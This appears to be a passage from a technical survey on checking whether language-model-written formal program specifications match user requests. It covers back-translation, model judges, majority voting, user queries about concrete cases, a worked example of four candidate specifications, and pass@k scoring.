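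If separate authors had written the code, the specification and the English description, a misreading by one of them would probably have caused a conflict. Sun and colleagues tested Clover, their 2023 checker, by introducing errors into one or two of these parts. They left out the case where all three change, partly because three altered parts that still agree are a correct solution to a different task. Clover can therefore detect a misreading only if the description comes from the user rather than from the model that misread the request.

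### Translating the specification back into English

In one of Clover's six checks, GPT-4 writes a new description from the specification alone. A separate call to GPT-4, with no memory of the first, then decides whether the new description and the original one describe exactly the same behaviour. In another check, GPT-4 writes a new specification from the description, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent to the existing one.

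Sun and colleagues tried both checks on 60 textbook programs and on faulty versions of them. They ran each check ten times and counted it as passed if any run succeeded.

| Version of the program | Translation into English rejects | New specification rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Weakened specification | 13 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Program and specification agree, but not with the description | 27 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

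The translation check missed 47 of the 60 weakened specifications. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or additional details when the two descriptions did not contradict each other. But a missing detail is what makes a specification too permissive. For example, the faulty sorting specification from the first section translates accurately as "Returns a list in ascending order", which sounds a lot like "sort the list".

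In another check, GPT-4 wrote programs from the specification alone. For 44 of the 60 weakened specifications, at least one of these programs matched the original on all five test inputs, so GPT-4 had probably guessed the missing requirements.

The new specifications worked much better, although some rejections may have happened only because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, the main reason the checks rejected correct versions. Together, the six checks accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 faulty versions. Current models would probably compare descriptions more carefully than GPT-4 did in 2023.

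Zeng and colleagues added a similar translation check to VeriEquivBench, because their equivalence score compares a specification only with its program. Grok 4 translates the specification, and Claude 4 Sonnet compares the translation with the request. In a trial on specifications of LeetCode problems, 82.98% passed. These specifications had already been filtered, so the trial gives little evidence of how many wrong ones would pass.

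Zeng and colleagues ultimately want the user to read the translation and correct any misunderstanding, although Claude stood in for the user in their experiments. Using a translation lets people who can't read Dafny take part, but they won't notice a fault in the specification if the translator describes what its author probably meant rather than what it says.

### Asking a model for a verdict

A language model can also read the request and the specification and judge whether they match. Agarwal and colleagues compared these judgments with the test results from Verus-SpecGym. Their judge was GPT-5.3-Codex, which had also written the specifications. For each specification, they gave it the problem statement, a few official tests and the specification itself.

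| Test result | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 310 | 26 |
| Failed at least one test | 49 | 142 |

The judge accepted 49 (25.7%) of the 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong. It was still a useful filter, since 36% of all 527 specifications in the comparison had failed a test, compared with only 14% of those it accepted. Some of the 26 rejections in the first row may be right, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong.

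Agarwal and colleagues did not try a different judge, so their experiment can't show how many of the errors came from the model repeating its own misreading.

Judges can also miss small changes that alter the meaning of a formula. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, made such changes to mathematical statements. LeanScorer, a judge based on a language model, accepted 42% of the altered versions. Yu and colleagues also note that judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same pair. Their own tool accepted none of the altered versions, but it needs a trusted formal statement for comparison, which a new request doesn't have.

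A rejection is easier to trust if the judge must also give an input and output that the specification handles wrongly, because the user can decide whether the output is right and a verifier can often determine whether the specification accepts it. The judge has no comparable example to give when it accepts a specification.

### Comparing several specifications of the same request

Clover's most effective check compared two specifications of the same description. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to many attempts at translating a mathematical problem into logic. Automatic provers group equivalent attempts, and attempts in larger groups score higher.

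One of their problems is to multiply 0.666… by 6, which gives 4. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the recurring decimal as 2/3 twice, as 0.66 once and as 0.6666 once. The two correct attempts form the largest group because the wrong ones differ from each other. But if GPT-4 had written 0.66 three times, the largest group would have been wrong. The method relies on correct attempts agreeing and wrong attempts differing from each other.

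Equivalence is also a crude way to compare mathematical statements. Li and colleagues' provers treat the correct version of this problem as equivalent to "4 = 4", so Li and colleagues combine the group score with a score for translation back into English. This improved GPT-4's accuracy by up to 10.7% over the baselines. In a more extreme example from Yu and colleagues, Lean can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, because both are true. Program specifications mostly avoid this weakness because they are conditions on inputs and outputs, rather than statements that are true or false on their own. Two specifications that agree on every input and output accept the same programs.

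We can roughly estimate how much a majority vote could help with program specifications from Agarwal and colleagues' three runs of GPT-5.3-Codex. Their totals imply that at least two runs passed the tests on 349 of the 581 tasks (60%), compared with 57% for an average single run.

Disagreement is more useful as a warning. On 237 tasks, some runs passed and others failed, so their specifications can't all have been equivalent. Comparing the specifications could have flagged these tasks for review.

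Agreement is less reassuring, because all three runs failed on 142 tasks and may sometimes have made the same mistake. Using different models should make shared errors less common, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 all failed on 95 tasks (16%). Some wordings also mislead both people and models. In the Alloy study, GPT-5 misread "colleagues" the same way many students did.

### Asking the user about concrete cases

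If two specifications disagree, one accepts some input-output pair that the other rejects. A user can settle the disagreement by looking at that pair, without reading either formula.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, does this with programs. It generates several candidate programs and tests from a request, runs every test on every program, and prioritizes tests that some programs pass and others fail. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might prompt the user to confirm that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements.

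In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), the user can answer that a test is consistent with what they want, inconsistent with it, or undefined because the input violates the precondition. When testing a specification, these answers can label the test as a positive test, a negative test for the postcondition, or a negative test for the precondition, respectively. In another version of TiCoder, the user supplies the correct output, so the model doesn't have to guess it.

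Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and tested programs rather than specifications, but people checking a specification would answer the same kind of question.

Users may not have to answer many questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) measured how soon TiCoder proposed a test that matched the user's intent. It did so in the first question for 61% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 73% of those in HumanEval. Within ten questions, it did so for 87% and 96%.

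Resolving one ambiguity does not make a specification correct, however. Lahiri gives a postcondition for the reading of "remove duplicates" that produces [1, 3, 4]. It has two requirements:

- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

This postcondition accepts [1, 3, 4] and rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], as the user would want. But it also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because it doesn't limit how often a number may occur in the *result*. If all the candidate specifications had this fault, comparing them would never raise a question about it. Searching for a second output that the specification allows, as in the previous section, could find [1, 1, 3, 4] and provide the next question for the user.

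### Using examples while writing the specification

Examples from the user can also expose errors before a specification is complete. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) presents a system that starts with an overall condition and fills in the details later. One task is to determine whether a single bomb can clear a grid of walls, and where to put it, given that a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. Expecto first writes the specification using two helper conditions, "the position is valid" and "a bomb there destroys every wall", and then defines each one.

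After each step, an SMT solver checks whether the unfinished specification could still accept the user's examples. In one example, the grid has a single cell, and the correct answer puts the bomb in row 1, column 1. If the model numbers rows and columns from zero when it defines valid positions, row 1 is outside the grid, so the specification rejects the correct answer no matter how the model defines the other helper. Expecto can then send the definition back for repair immediately.

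Lee and Heo used GPT-4.1-mini to measure the effect of giving Expecto three examples per task, few enough for a user to write by hand. The number of specifications that passed their evaluation rose from 93 to 103 on the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, and from 40 to 59 on 127 harder problems from the APPS collection.

The evaluation was fairly lenient. Lee and Heo made negative tests by pairing inputs with the correct outputs for other inputs, and a specification only had to reject more than half of them. Expecto's results stayed fairly stable when they raised this threshold. However, the correct output for one input is often obviously wrong for another, so these tests may not expose subtle faults.

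Expecto did much worse on real software. For 501 methods from Java projects with known bugs, only 42 of its specifications (8%) accepted all the correct behaviour and exposed the bug. Another 401 accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug. An older tool's specifications did both for only 6 methods with one prompt and 14 with another.

### Scores that do not measure faithfulness

In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of evaluation to see what each reveals about a specification. They took 350 tasks from VERINA and CLEVER and had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for them in four setups. They recorded whether Lean accepted each specification, how closely it resembled the reference, and whether a prover could show the two were equivalent. For VERINA, they also ran tests and used LeanScorer to rate how well each specification matched the request.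 LeanScorer's average scores for the four setups ranged from 0.66 to 0.76.

The test results show little about how often GPT-5.6 Sol misunderstood a request. The evaluator recorded 469 attempts as not passing, but 357 of these were affected by errors in the evaluation software, and there was not enough evidence to confirm a fault in the other 112. One specification, for removing duplicates from a list and sorting it, appears to be right but scored zero on both positive and negative tests because Lean could not evaluate the formula.

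One comparison involves a faulty reference specification. For the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3, GPT-5.6 Sol's specification requires the correct answer, 3. CLEVER's reference also accepts 999, because a misplaced condition leaves the result unconstrained unless the base is zero.

Nair and colleagues got clearer results from specifications they wrote themselves. The request is to return any integer *y* larger than a given integer *x*, and the program must handle the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

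| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| true | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| true | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| false | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The specification in the last row is vacuous, but an evaluation that scores only postconditions would give it perfect marks. The experiment doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

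### What ambiguous requests leave to the user

Language models and provers can translate, judge and compare specifications without human help, and can choose which cases to ask about, but the answers have to come from the user or someone who knows what the user wants.

The automated checks are weakest when the request is ambiguous. "Remove duplicates from the list" reasonably translates the specification for either reading of Lahiri's example into English, so both specifications match the request. A judge has no good grounds for rejecting either one. A majority vote selects the reading models choose most often, which may not be what the user meant.

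Concrete cases can distinguish the two readings only if the user knows which output is right. Lahiri's postcondition also accepts [4, 3, 1], and the request doesn't mention order. If order doesn't matter to the user, the specification should allow any order, even though DafnyCert would then classify it as weak. If the user has never thought about order, there is no intention for a check to recover, so the user has to decide.

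## Worked example: judging four candidate specifications

Suppose a user asks for a program that returns the position of the first largest element of a non-empty list *s*, counting from zero. For [3, 1, 3], the answer is 0. A language model writes four candidate specifications. They all have the precondition that the list is not empty, and they all require the result *r* to be a valid position in the list. They differ in the rest of the postcondition:

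| Candidate | Further requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | No element is larger than s[r] | ∀i. s[i] ≤ s[r] |
| B | A, and every earlier element is smaller | A ∧ ∀i < r. s[i] < s[r] |
| C | Every other element is smaller | ∀i ≠ r. s[i] < s[r] |
| D | A, and every later element is smaller | A ∧ ∀i > r. s[i] < s[r] |

Only B is right. A allows the position of any largest element, C requires the largest element to be unique, and D selects the last largest element instead of the first. Since *i* ranges only over positions in the list, a short loop can evaluate each formula on a test without a prover.

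### Tests that all four pass

The developer starts with two positive tests, ([5], 0) and ([1, 4, 2], 1), and one negative test, ([1, 4, 2], 0). All four candidates accept both correct outputs. They all reject the wrong one, because 4 is larger than 1.

More tests like these would not help. If the largest number occurs only once, each candidate accepts its position and no other, so the candidates can disagree only on lists where the largest number is repeated. Only 0.15% of lists of three random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 have such a tie. A suite of 756 such lists, the average number of positive tests in COINS, would have about a one in three chance of containing no tie. Drawing the numbers from 1 to 3 instead raises the share of lists with a tie to 44%.

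### Adding a list with a tie

The developer now adds the positive test ([3, 1, 3], 0). C and D reject this correct output because the element at position 2 is not smaller than the one at position 0. That leaves only A and B.

No positive test can eliminate A, because A accepts every correct output. The negative test ([3, 1, 3], 2) eliminates A because A accepts this wrong output, since no element is larger than 3. B rejects it because the earlier 3 is not smaller than the later one.

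A correct program can supply the positive test but not the negative one. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a study of model-written postconditions, extended its test suites by using the test generator Pynguin to run the correct program on new inputs. The outputs were all correct, so the new postcondition tests were all positive.

A mutant can supply the negative test. Here is a correct program in Python:

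```
def first_largest(s):
    r = 0
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] > s[r]:
            r = i
    return r
```

One of the simple rules in COINS changes 0 to 1. If the program starts with `r = 1`, it returns 2 for [3, 1, 3], which is the wrong output the developer needs. But the mutant produces such an output only if the inputs include a list with a tie.

The labels also have to match the request. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) includes a test for a binary search that may return any position of the number it finds. When the program searches [1, 4, 4, 6] for 4, the test requires the result to be 1 or 2, with a comment that neither value is guaranteed. A specification that required the first position would be too restrictive for that request. B would have the same fault if the user had asked for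 the position of *a* largest element.

### Running the single-output check

The single-output check could have exposed A and C even if nobody had thought to test a tie. The request has exactly one right answer for each list, so a correct specification must allow exactly one output.

To check A, we look for a second program that also satisfies it but behaves differently. Changing `>` to `>=` in the program above makes it return the index of the *last* largest element. Both versions satisfy A, but for [3, 1, 3] the original returns 0 and the changed version returns 2, so A is too permissive.

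C allows no output for [3, 1, 3], so no program can meet it. Calling a program twice and comparing the results would not reveal this, because C never allows more than one output. If it allowed two positions, the element at each would have to be smaller than the element at the other, which is impossible. The fault appears only when the verifier has to accept a program that meets C. That proof always fails, but a failed proof could also mean that the verifier needs a hint. Trying all three positions in [3, 1, 3] confirms that the fault is in C.

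B passes the check. Suppose it allowed two positions, *p* and *q*, with *p* < *q*. Because B allows *q*, the earlier element s[p] must be smaller than s[q]. Because B allows *p*, no element can be larger than s[p]. These contradict each other, so B allows at most one output, and the program above shows that it allows at least one. D passes by the same argument in reverse, and the version of the program with `>=` satisfies it.

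| Check | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ([5], 0), correct | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| ([1, 4, 2], 1), correct | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| ([1, 4, 2], 0), wrong | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| ([3, 1, 3], 0), correct | accepts | accepts | wrongly rejects | wrongly rejects |
| ([3, 1, 3], 2), wrong | wrongly accepts | rejects | rejects | wrongly accepts |
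| Outputs allowed for [3, 1, 3] | 0 and 2 | 0 | none | 2 |
| Single-output check | fails | passes | fails | passes |

### Choosing between B and D

B and D both pass the single-output check, because each allows exactly one output for each input. A model that misread "first" as "last" could write both D and the `>=` version of the program, and the program would satisfy D. Only a labelled test with a tie, or a check against the request, can show that D is wrong.

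One way to check both specifications against the request is to translate them back into English. The translations should differ in a single word, so whoever compares them with the request has to notice it. If a language model makes the comparison, the developer should first find out how often it misses such details. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and Henniger, 2026) provides 3,234 pairs for this purpose, each with a plain-language requirement, a formal statement and a label saying whether they match. In a third of the pairs, the formal statement is a rewrite with the same meaning, so a judge cannot score well just by detecting edits.

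Asking the user is simpler here. B and D disagree on [3, 1, 3], so the developer can ask whether the answer should be 0 or 2. The reply settles the choice between B and D and gives the developer a labelled test for any later draft.

### The steps in order of cost

The cheapest checks should come first, so that the expensive ones run only on candidates that are still plausible.

| Step | When to stop | What to record |
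|---|---|---|
| 1. Compile the specification | If it doesn't compile, repair or discard it | Version of the tool, error message |
| 2. Run the labelled tests | If it fails a test, confirm the label and reject it | Source of the inputs and labels, number of tests of each kind, the failed test |
| 3. For tests that cannot run, try to prove both acceptance and rejection | When one proof succeeds, or when the budget runs out and the test stays unknown | Prover, number of attempts, time limit |
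| 4. If the request has one right answer, run the single-output check | When there is a proof, a second output or an input with no output, or when the budget runs out | The evidence, the verifier and its budget |
| 5. If there is a trusted reference specification, try to prove equivalence | When there is a proof or a counterexample, or when the budget runs out | Version of the reference, prover, budget |
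| 6. Check the remaining candidates against the request | When the user has settled every difference found | Questions and answers, any model used as a judge |

With only the first three tests, all four candidates reach step 4. That step eliminates A and C, and the user's answer in step 6 eliminates D. When the two tests for ties are included, only B gets past step 2.

A repaired specification should go back to step 1, because fixing one fault can introduce another. Someone who learns that A allows two outputs for [3, 1, 3] might replace "no element is larger" with "every other element is smaller". That turns A into C, which allows no output for this list.

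Proofs are the main reason to order the steps by how much computation they require. Yang and colleagues needed more than 100,000 proof attempts for their experiments with COINS.

Each proof or search also needs a time limit, because unsuccessful ones can use a large share of the computing time. DafnyCert spent 58 hours of computing time on 3,910 programs, and 27% of that time went to the 9% of programs it failed to certify. Silva and colleagues limited each search for a second program to 300 seconds, and 97 searches ran out of time.

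A time limit makes the result depend on the computer's speed. For the proofs of strength, Silva and colleagues therefore limited the amount of work the SMT solver could do, which makes the outcome easier to reproduce. Random searches can also give different results each time, so VERINA's published test code fixes the random seed at 42.

An evaluation should also record why a result is missing. Nair and colleagues store each result with its scope, denominator, running time and status, so that a timeout or a software error doesn't count as a score of zero.

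### From verdicts to a benchmark score

The same verdicts can be used to score a model on a benchmark. Suppose a model writes one specification for each of 100 tasks, with these results:

| Verdict | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Proved correct against the reference | 10 |
| Passed the tests, but not proved | 40 |
| Refuted | 25 |
| Unknown | 10 |
| Did not compile | 15 |

VERINA's method counts both proofs and passed tests as successes. The score therefore lies between (10 + 40) / 100 = 50%, if all the unknown specifications are wrong, and (10 + 40 + 10) / 100 = 60%, if they are all right.

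The 15 specifications that did not compile stay in the denominator. Leaving them out would raise the range to 59–71% and reward the model for writing invalid code. Nair and colleagues found a similar problem with missing specifications. On CLEVER, all the specifications from one of their four setups passed Lean's type checker, but that setup returned specifications for only 135 of the 161 tasks, so its success rate over all tasks was 84%.

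Comparisons between systems should also use the same tasks. Nair and colleagues measured how closely the specifications from each setup resembled the references, but the measurement failed on many tasks. One setup ranked second of four when they averaged all the results available for each setup, but last on the 32 VERINA tasks where all four had results.

The range from 50% to 60% reflects only the unknown verdicts. It counts the 40 specifications that passed the tests as correct, although some may have faults that the tests missed, as A did before the developer added a tie. Proofs, refutations and compilation errors alone establish only that between 10% and 60% of the specifications are correct. A benchmark should therefore publish all five counts along with the score. With only 100 tasks, chance could also easily move the measured rate 10 percentage points above or below a true success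 rate of 50%.

### Several attempts at each task

A model may write a good specification on one attempt and a bad one on the next, so benchmarks often ask for several. They then report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it for each task by generating *n* answers, counting the number *c* that pass, and calculating

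pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

For example, suppose a model writes five specifications for a task and two of them pass. There are ten ways to choose two of the five, and three of these choices contain only failures. With n = 5, c = 2 and k = 2,

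pass@2 = 1 − C(3, 2) / C(5, 2) = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

For a single attempt, the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.4 here. Ye and colleagues calculated VERINA's pass@1 scores from five answers per task.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@2 directly from the observed success rate of 0.4, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, is biased. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75. If many researchers each generated five answers, their estimates would average 0.70 with this method and 0.75 with Chen and colleagues' formula.

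A single estimate from five answers can still be far off. In the same example, about 19% of the researchers would see at most one success and estimate pass@2 at 0.4 or lower. Averaging over many tasks or generating more answers per task reduces this noise. Chen and colleagues generated 200 per task. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, describes a method that needs fewer answers because it combines information from different tasks.

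Unknown verdicts also turn pass@k into a range. If one of the three specifications that did not pass is unknown rather than wrong, *c* could be 2 or 3, so pass@2 lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes independent attempts. Successive repairs aren't independent, because each builds on the last attempt. Faria and colleagues therefore report repairs separately, as repair@k. They combined Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to add specifications and proof hints to 110 Dafny programs. Together, the models succeeded on 57.3% of the programs within five independent attempts, but on 98.2% when they could make up to eight repairs using the verifier's error messages. Ye and colleagues use the name pass@k for both kinds of attempt in their proof experiments, so anyone reporting a score should state which kind it measures.

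A high pass@k helps developers only if they can recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues had a version of their Codex model write 100 programs for each HumanEval problem. At least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems, but the program to which the model gave the highest average probability passed on only 44.5%. The four candidates in this section would earn a perfect pass@4 because one of them, B, is correct. With only the first three tests, a developer would have no reason to prefer B to the other three.
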